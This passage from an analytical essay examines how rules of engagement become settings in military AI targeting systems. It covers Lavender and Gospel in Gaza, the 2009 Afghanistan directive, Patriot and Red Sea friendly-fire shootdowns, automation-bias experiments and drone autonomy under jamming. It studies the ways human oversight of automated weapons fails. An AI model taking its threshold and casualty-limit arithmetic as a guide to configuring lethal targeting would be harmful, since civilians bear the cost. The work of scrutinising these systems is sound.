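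If Congress wrote limits into law, they would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. The Senate's draft defence act would do this for some safeguards. Laws would also meet the objection that nobody elected the people who set a company's limits.

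## Do rules of engagement restrain a machine or only license it?

Once a weapon is in service, its use depends on the rules of engagement that commanders issue. A soldier applies these rules with some judgement, but a machine can apply them only after someone has turned them into settings, such as numbers, lists and lines on a map.

### From orders to settings

Some orders are easy to turn into machine settings. An order to attack enemy armour becomes a list of vehicle types in the weapon's target library, an order to stay out of a town becomes a boundary the weapon may not cross, and an order to strike only before dawn becomes a timer. Forces have mostly been able to rely on such settings so far because, as Sari (2026) points out, they have mainly used autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects better sensors and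 software to extend the use of these weapons to more kinds of targets and places.

A confidence threshold is harder to choose. Recognition software gives each object or person a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before an attack. American rules of engagement commonly demand "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that a target is lawful. Whoever configures the software has to turn reasonable certainty into a number, such as 70 or 95 percent, which a soldier never has to do. The score also may not be a true probability. A score of 0.9 can be taken to mean the software is right nine times in ten only if testers have checked it in similar conditions. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that protection for civilians can gradually weaken when armies substitute such outputs for the qualitative judgements the law requires.

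The hardest setting to build into a weapon is the number of civilian deaths a commander will accept per target, since few weapons can tell how many people are inside a house. Planners usually estimate the deaths beforehand and compare the estimate with a limit. Some limits forbid any strike above them, while others only determine which rank must approve it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July of that year, The New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all. Commanders may have dropped other plans because they expected him to refuse, but the rule's only visible effect was to license strikes.

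A fixed limit is also hard to reconcile with the law of war, which requires attackers to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack. A single limit of ten civilian deaths would permit ten whether the target was a cook or a general. Even separate limits for different targets would not account for what killing a particular general would achieve on a particular day. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, accepts that targeting software can help protect civilians but raises concerns about its effects on human thinking and accountability.

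SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, notes that a false identification by targeting software does harm only if a person acts on it. But that person may not have chosen the software's settings. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are operating to Australia's standard or the ally's. In practice, according to The Cove, Australians deployed with allies work to whichever standard the ally has built into the tool.

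### The same machine with different settings

An invented example shows how much the settings matter. Suppose targeting software scores 800 people in a month as possible fighters. It gives 200 of them a score of 0.9 or more, and 95 percent of those are fighters. The other 600 score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 80 percent of those are fighters. In both groups, a strike would kill no bystanders in 50 percent of cases, two in 30 percent and ten in 20 percent. Assume that staff approve every target that meets the settings, that their estimates of bystander deaths are correct and that every strike kills its target.

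| Lowest score allowed | Bystander deaths allowed per target | Attacks | Fighters killed | Civilians killed by mistaken identity | Bystanders killed | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 160 | 152 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 640 | 536 | 104 | 480 | 584 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 520 | 530 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 800 | 670 | 130 | 2,080 | 2,210 |

Loosening both settings multiplies attacks by five and civilian deaths by about seventeen. Lowering only the threshold mostly adds attacks, with civilian deaths per attack rising from 0.80 to 0.91. Raising only the limit on bystander deaths adds 40 attacks but increases civilian deaths per attack to 2.65.

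The software is the same in every row of this example, and a test report would describe it the same way each time. But the share of targets who are not fighters rises from 5 percent to 16 percent when the threshold falls, so a claim that such software is "95 percent accurate" means little without the threshold. Even in an autonomous weapon, changing the threshold would require a new senior review only if officials considered the change substantial.

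### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, is the best-known case of a force using targeting software under permissive rules. Much of the public evidence comes from unnamed officers. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Another system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggested buildings and other structures as targets. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" in an earlier +972 report, recounted by The Conversation.

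One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people Lavender marked changed constantly, because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the software marked police officers and civil defence workers. The sources also said that the army authorised general use of the software after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that it had identified the person's affiliation correctly in about 90 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. But a sample drawn under one definition is weak evidence of the error rate among names added under a broader one.

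Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each name. If they mainly confirmed that the target was male, as the sources said, they removed few of these errors. At that pace, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army set the limit at 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking operative and, on several occasions, accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. SiliconANGLE (2024) relays a similar account given to The Guardian, in which an officer added that nobody wanted to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people. Other software alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family. A strike there would usually endanger more bystanders than one elsewhere, so the limit mattered more there.

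The army denies most of this. The IDF told The Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that the army did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. IDF (2024), an official account last updated in October 2026, calls it "completely false" that the two tools select targets autonomously or that the army uses them in breach of international law. According to this account, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike. The account adds that staff must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike individually, not by category.

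The army's description of its procedures does not show how officers used them. It gives no figures for the time analysts spent on a name, the share of names they rejected or the number of civilian deaths they could accept. The officers were describing practice in the first weeks of the war, and people under pressure can complete a required independent examination in seconds. But the two accounts directly conflict on the limits for civilian deaths, because a standard allowance of 15 or 20 deaths for every junior operative is an assessment by category.

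Later reporting supports the officers on this point. A New York Times investigation published in December 2024, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that on the afternoon of 7 October 2023 the Israeli high command had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even on low-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts, officers had often needed to show that a strike would harm no civilians. The newspaper also found that staff often estimated how many people were in a building from mobile phone use across the surrounding neighbourhood, so even a strict limit would have relied on poor estimates. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said it had continued to obey the law.

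The sources do not show how many people would have died without the software. The army could have used the same limits with human analysts, who would have produced names more slowly. The software probably added enough targets for a permissive rule to apply thousands of times. The Cove argues that an army needs a clear procedure whether its officers have 20 seconds or 200 and whether the list has 37,000 names or 3,700. That is correct, but an army could follow a clear procedure that accepts 20 deaths per junior fighter.

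The army also tightened its rules. The New York Times found that from November 2023, amid an international outcry, the army halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. Abraham's sources said that by the spring the army had stopped producing junior targets in large numbers for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure, but also because most homes were already damaged and displacement had made people harder to locate.

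### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

General Stanley McChrystal, the American who led NATO's force in Afghanistan, instead tightened the rules in July 2009, two months after an American air strike in the village of Granai killed dozens of civilians. In a new tactical directive, he told leaders at all levels to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die, and allowed strikes on residential compounds only under narrow conditions, which remained secret. Troops could still call for air support in self-defence when they had no other option. McChrystal acted mainly for strategic reasons, because he believed that killing civilians would turn Afghans against the force and could lose the war.

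The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths each year. Its annual reports gave these figures:

| Year | All civilian deaths | Deaths caused by Afghan government and international forces | Of these, deaths from air strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,118 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 440 | 171 |

Between 2008 and 2010, civilian deaths from air strikes fell by 69 percent while civilian deaths from all causes rose by 31 percent. The United States sent tens of thousands more troops during this period and insurgents killed more civilians each year, so a lull in the fighting does not explain the fall. According to US Air Force figures, aircraft released about 5,000 weapons in both 2008 and 2010, and fewer in 2009. Air strikes therefore killed far fewer civilians per weapon released, as one would expect from a rule about where to strike.

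The directive may not have caused the whole fall. McChrystal's predecessor had already tightened the rules in 2008, so some of the improvement may have begun earlier. The 2009 figures also combine six months before the directive with six months after it. More troops on the ground could also have given pilots better information. UN staff could not reach every site, and the old rules no longer applied in any comparable part of the country. The UN mission did attribute the decline to steps international forces took to reduce the risk to civilians.

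A later loosening of the rules makes a causal link more likely. In 2017 the United States dropped a requirement that its forces or their Afghan partners be close to the enemy before it could carry out certain air strikes. The UN mission counted 250 civilian deaths from air strikes by international and Afghan forces in 2016 and 700 in 2019. This time the number of weapons released by American and allied aircraft grew even faster than the deaths, from about 1,300 to about 7,400. The looser rule seems to have increased deaths mainly by permitting more attacks, as a lower threshold does in the invented example.

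People could still get around the directive. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz called for an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers after reporting an imminent threat, although his troops were not in contact with the enemy. The American pilots suggested first flying low to scatter the crowd around the tankers, but he declined, and the strike killed dozens of civilians. A software setting that depended on the same false report would not have protected them any better.

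The directive also had drawbacks. Four days after Kunduz, American trainers and Afghan troops were ambushed at Ganjgal, and officers at headquarters repeatedly refused their requests for artillery. Five Americans died as a result of the battle. Critics blamed the rules, but military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters. General David Petraeus, who took over from McChrystal, revised the directive in August 2010. He stressed the right of self-defence and forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval, because some of them had been stricter than the directive required.

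### American rules since 2025

The Pentagon's leaders now regard such restrictions mainly as a burden. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. In September he told generals and admirals that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement". The dismissed lawyers led the corps that advises commanders on what the rules permit, though they did not approve individual strikes themselves. Lawyers still in the corps could see what had happened to their superiors and might be more reluctant to object.

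The administration also loosened the rules themselves. The Intercept (2025) reported that Trump had given commanders more freedom to authorise air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people they could target. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, who said that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force, broadened target categories and inflated threat assessments. If a force has written its rules into software, officials can make changes like these in every headquarters at once.

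Staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths lost their jobs in the same period. In 2022 the Pentagon had adopted a plan that placed specialists in its commands to map where civilians were, examine the risks of planned attacks and investigate afterwards. The department had hired more than 160 people for this programme by the end of 2024, according to research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict cited in Just Security. The Army closed its own office, which had an annual budget of $7 million, in 2025, according to Military.com's *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Pentagon was also developing an AI assistant to speed up the assessments that remained.

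Some officers objected on military grounds. In a memo quoted by ProPublica, leaders at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, wrote that the programme had improved their accuracy, "making us more lethal". The Joint Staff disputed an Army claim that the programme was redundant. ProPublica (2026) reported that in April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its planned size. Officials could remove the centre's staff but could not abolish it without Congress, which had required it by law.

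In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Air Force general David Deptula offers a better argument for looser rules. He doubts that a targeting system designed to fight insurgents would suit a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. Staff could not spend days studying each of thousands of targets. But many of those targets would be ships, aircraft and missile launchers away from civilians, so a strict limit on civilian deaths would seldom delay an attack on them. Deptula's objection is stronger for targets in cities, but dropping the analysis there would also cause the most deaths.

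It is too early to say how many deaths these changes have caused. Monitoring groups have recorded a surge in reported civilian casualties in Somalia and Yemen, according to ProPublica, but American strikes there also increased sharply. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the cuts have contributed to more civilian casualties, and points to strikes on a migrant detention centre in Yemen and a school in Minab, Iran. That is plausible, since the specialists' job was to find civilians near a target before an attack. But the casualty reports alone don't show how much of the increase came from losing those staff and how much from carrying out more strikes.

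In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how staff choose and process targets. Bloomberg revealed this in June after seeing internal documents, and the Pentagon has not published the text. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report. Under existing procedures a human operator initiates each action, but the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under a person's supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders control every engagement.

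Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, interprets the change as moving people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. The phrase he quotes, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", does not establish that, because an action could be a request for more satellite pictures, a proposed target or an attack, and these need very different amounts of supervision. He also quotes the doctrine's caution against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Because doctrine does not itself authorise anyone to fire, much will depend on the settings and rules of engagement that commanders adopt under it, which are usually secret.

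### Whose restraint?

According to the obedience argument, oversight transmits a commander's wishes and cannot correct them. The evidence from Gaza mostly supports this. If the officers' accounts are right, analysts and approving officers carried out a permissive policy, and each human check confirmed that a target met it. In Afghanistan, oversight also transmitted the commander's wishes, since pilots and ground commanders became more careful after their general ordered them to. But the change in deaths from air strikes was large, even though the forces used much the same aircraft and bombs before and after the directive. This counts against the conclusion that oversight gives weak protection, because people who carry out a commander's wishes can protect civilians well when the commander wants them to.

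Outside pressure can also change commanders' wishes. Before McChrystal's directive, President Hamid Karzai had complained for years about air strikes, and the UN had been publishing its counts of civilian casualties. In Gaza, American pressure was reportedly one reason the Israeli army stopped large-scale attacks on junior targets in their homes. Karzai and the American officials didn't review individual strikes for the forces concerned, but they made a permissive rule harder to keep for the people who could change it. That may be the closest anyone came to correcting a commander's wishes.

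Petraeus's 2010 order is a problem for the stronger version of the obedience argument. Subordinates had added restrictions that their commander did not want, and he had to tell them to stop. Such caution could be harmful, as at Ganjgal, but it shows that people in a chain of command alter orders as they pass them on. A weapon with fixed settings would not add such restrictions, nor would it exceed a strict limit in anger, as a soldier might. If settings replaced subordinates, the obedience argument would therefore be truer than it is of human armies, and the choice of commander and the pressure on that commander would matter more.

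## Can a person approving or watching an attack stop a wrong one?

The last person who can prevent a mistaken attack is often the supervisor at the screen, whatever settings a commander chooses. The supervisor needs enough time to notice an error, think and respond, and needs information from somewhere other than the machine to check its conclusions against. Knowing how the system tends to fail helps the supervisor decide which conclusions to doubt. The supervisor also needs the authority to stop an attack and some confidence that superiors will not punish a reasonable decision to hold fire.

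### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches interceptors unless an operator stops it. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override".

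Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each interception. The Army was pleased with the results and came to trust the mode too much, which Hawley warned against in an unpublished 1992 paper.

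In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

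According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. But the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were so broad that the Tornado's descent matched them, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The US Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

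The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about.

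After this accident, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computer could not fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and hit a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died instantly, according to The Register (2004).

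An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair, because the board judged with hindsight and the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. He also blames the design of the automatic mode, which gave operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire on their own initiative, even in self-defence. The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire, taught crews to question the computer's classifications and put incidents like those of 2003 into their training. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure in the Tornado's identification system. But Hawley reported in 2017 that Patriot training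 was not much longer than before, that operators changed jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still happened when tests departed from the script.

The shootdowns support the timing argument, since the broad criteria, the training and the missing equipment had made a mistake likely before the Tornado appeared on the screen. They don't show how often supervision works, because inquiries follow attacks that went wrong, not mistaken launches that an operator prevented. The Register quotes a witness who saw a Raytheon technician burst in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!", but militaries don't routinely publish counts of such interventions.

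### Approving the wrong shot

Requiring a person to approve each launch does not prevent mistaken attacks if that person is as badly informed as the machine. In December 2024 the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg approved missile launches against two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an aircraft after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane's length or two behind the second aircraft.

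Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, as had the system for identifying friendly aircraft. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and mistook the jets for enemy missiles. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed signs that the target was friendly, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

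According to Task & Purpose, the investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Formal authority to object does little to stop a wrong attack if nobody expects objections to succeed.

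The way a weapon is set up also determines whether an operator who does nothing prevents an attack or allows it. Psychologists have found that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This tendency may make an operator more reluctant to fire a weapon that needs approval, but in automatic mode it favours letting the attack proceed, because the operator has to act to stop it.

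Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft have continued. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 on 4 December. The F-16's pilot survived. Investigators had not yet explained what the people who fired on the F-16 could see or how much they relied on automation.

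### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, supposedly from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most.

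Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to a robot even when its advice was random. They tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online in two separate experiments. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which kind it was, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

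When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. After the robot's input, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. Participants changed their answers even though the robot had told them that it could be wrong and the instructions had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

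But the task was hard, and participants never learned whether they had answered correctly. Those in the online experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and it is reasonable to defer to a judge that seems better. Their mistake was assuming, without evidence, that the robot was competent. A military can make that mistake less likely by telling operators how often a system has been wrong in similar conditions.

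Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. In both of their experiments, participants answered before receiving the robot's advice, and most still changed their answers when the robot's answer differed. A quick first answer is therefore not enough, though more time to think might help.

None of these participants was chosen for military experience. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets changed their answer after 14 percent of recommendations and the civilians after 23 percent. The cadets were also less likely to believe that AI is more accurate than people.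 Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, possibly because of their training.

The result is encouraging but does not establish that training reduced the bias. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, whereas the civilians managed 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the civilians might have changed more answers even if they had trusted AI no more than the cadets did. Changing an answer can also correct a mistake. And the cadets were students answering a survey, without the pressure of a real missile attack.

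In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, participants considered military dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a person. Several distrusted the robot's moral judgement, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people may not notice how much advice has influenced them, and someone who distrusts a computer's moral judgement may still trust it completely to recognise a truck.

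More accurate software can make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose software is wrong about 1 percent of targets, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the mistakes in a training exercise full of them. In service, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share, because they will seldom see a mistake and will be less alert to one. More than 0.1 percent of targets would then be wrong even after review.

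### How review time shrinks

The average time per target is the number of reviewers times the length of their shift, divided by the number of targets. The table assumes that every reviewer works eight hours without a break and that one person reviews each target.

| Targets proposed per day | Time for each with 10 reviewers | Time for each with 50 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 10 minutes each |
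|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 minutes | 4 hours | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 24 minutes | 21 |
| 10,000 | 29 seconds | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 209 |

The middle row is realistic. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral quoted in The Innovator, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. If ten reviewers had to handle ten times as many proposals, they would have close to the 20 seconds for each that Israeli officers described in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong.

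An army could hire more reviewers, but armies often buy targeting software to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues report that, with the Maven Smart System, about 20 people in an American unit matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Many of the people no longer needed would not have been checking targets, but some might have noticed a mistake while doing other work.

A rise in rejections can also hide a decline in the quality of review. Suppose that 5 percent of proposals are wrong and that reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong ones when they have several minutes for each proposal. Out of 1,000 proposals, they reject 30 wrong targets and approve 20. If the software then produces 10,000 proposals with the same error rate, and the hurried reviewers catch only 20 percent of the errors, they reject 100 wrong targets and approve 400. Anyone who counted only the rejections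 would think the review had become more effective, although mistaken approvals had risen twentyfold.

A team that can properly review 800 targets a day but receives 1,000 will have a backlog of 1,400 after a week. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, expect reviewers in this position to approve targets in batches, defer to the AI or change its settings without permission. The force could still claim that a human approved every strike. A commander who wants proper review therefore has to let targets wait, and some will move or disappear before anyone reviews them.

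Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defences that must react immediately. A legal minimum would stop designers from reducing the time to almost nothing. But five seconds is far too short to check an unfamiliar target, and at that rate one person could make 5,760 decisions in an eight-hour shift. The drone in Trabucco's story gave its operator about fourteen seconds, so it would have met the requirement.

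### Is human review an illusion?

Some critics think more time would not help, because people cannot see why an AI system chose a target. Maoz (2026) argues in *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion* that we don't really understand the inner workings of AI. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people cannot readily challenge a decision if even engineers cannot understand the reasoning behind it.

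This argument is stronger for some targets than for others. A reviewer can often tell whether a target is correct without knowing how the software found it. If software marks a building as a missile depot, someone can examine recent photographs, look for a school on the map or ask a nearby unit. A claim that a particular man is a fighter is much harder to check when the evidence is a pattern in thousands of phone records. The reviewer may have no other source and no practical way to repeat the analysis, and then even a conscientious reviewer has little chance of catching a mistake.

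Supervision also fails for reasons other than opacity. The Patriot's software followed fixed rules that engineers could trace, but its operators still trusted a wrong classification. An explanation of how the computer reached that classification might have helped them, but a working link to headquarters would probably have helped more.

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) identifies a problem that would remain even if operators had enough time and a good explanation. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and if the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the display until the operators accept them. Davidovic imagines software that correctly identifies a target beside something that resembles a school bus. The operators keep hesitating, so the developers remove the bus-like image from the display,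 and the operators' decisions become more accurate.

The change is an improvement as long as the software is right. But there may be a real school bus beside the target, and the operator will no longer see the detail that would have caused doubt. Developers could guard against this by including deliberately wrong recommendations in the tests and measuring how many of them operators reject. A display that led operators to accept every recommendation would then fail, even if they did excellently on the correct ones.

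*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military software often has confusing displays because operators can comment only during the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design. Involving them earlier could give them the second source of information that the Patriot crew lacked, though it would not make an opaque model understandable.

Some military writers want to spend less effort on the operator's place in the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) points out that "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, so it can describe a person who understands nothing. DiNapoli wants meaningful human control at several stages of a system's development and use. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate judgement throughout an engagement instead of concentrating on what an operator can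 do after activating a weapon. Both proposals are sensible, but they should not be a reason to neglect the final check, because planners cannot foresee everything that will be near a target when the weapon arrives.

### When human control makes things worse

A person in the loop can also cause harm. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. The passengers could have been saved if the crew had trusted the system more.

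Missile defence gives the clearest reason to limit live control. If 30 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve each interception, the operator can approve only 12 and the other 18 get through, even if every decision is correct. Hawley, who is otherwise pessimistic about automated weapons, accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against such attacks. He warns that operators who distrust the machine too much can be overwhelmed.

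The Air Force's response to the 2003 shootdowns had the same weakness. The Air Force began requiring its permission for every Patriot launch, which prevented further mistakes, but crews often had too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrived. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop, so no one died because of the new rule.

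Davidovic concludes that whether to keep a person in the loop should depend on which arrangement works better in practice. Aegis already allows a compromise, since it has four levels of autonomy and a commander can choose different levels for different threats. A captain might let it fire automatically at fast missiles over open sea but require approval for anything that could be an airliner. The supervisor then has fewer decisions to make and more time for the ones that need judgement. This depends on the system classifying objects correctly, which the Patriot failed to do when it treated the Tornado as a missile.

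The need for speed is a much weaker argument against reviewing strikes on buildings or on people who pose no immediate threat. A delay may let the target escape, but the attacker usually isn't seconds away from being hit by a missile. Close combat falls in between, because soldiers risk being killed if they take time to avoid killing the wrong person.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, a Modern War Institute essay, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that people should keep the decision in such fighting. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

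Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few objects to misidentify. On the ground, he argues, soldiers have to infer what people intend. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks AI compares such a scene with statistical patterns but does not judge it, and that more data and computing power will not remove this limit.

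His own case weakens that argument, because an experienced leader with several sources of information still made the wrong decision. It also does not show that machines will always be worse at inferring intentions. It better supports his more modest proposal to use AI to inform the decision. He thinks software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Such software would check the leader's judgement, instead of leaving a human supervisor to check the machine's. It could prompt the leader to look again, but it could not fire if the leader did nothing.

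## Does control last when the radio link is jammed?

A supervisor can call off an attack only while connected to the weapon. In Ukraine that connection is usually a radio link, and each army constantly jams the other's links. The war therefore tests whether armies keep a person in control when doing so means fewer of their attacks succeed.

### From steering to choosing

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio until impact, using live video from the drone. A jammer disrupts these signals with radio noise. It works best near the target, where the jammer is close and the pilot is far away. Trees and buildings can also block the signal as the drone dives, so the pilot often loses the link just before impact.

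One remedy is for the pilot to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, because no jammer can interfere with the signals in the cable. StrategyPage's *Winning* estimates that 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's use such cables. But a cable can snag or break, and Army Technology, a trade publication, relays a report that fibre-optic drones miss their targets as much as 80 percent of the time.

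The other remedy is software, which can take over the pilot's work in three steps.

| Step | What the software does | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Follows an object that the pilot has marked on the screen and steers the drone into it | Which object to attack |
| Target recognition | Compares the camera's view with what it learned from training images and marks likely targets | Which of the marked objects are real targets, and whether to attack them |
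| Target selection | Attacks an object that matches its list without waiting for confirmation | The types of target, the area, the time and whether to launch |

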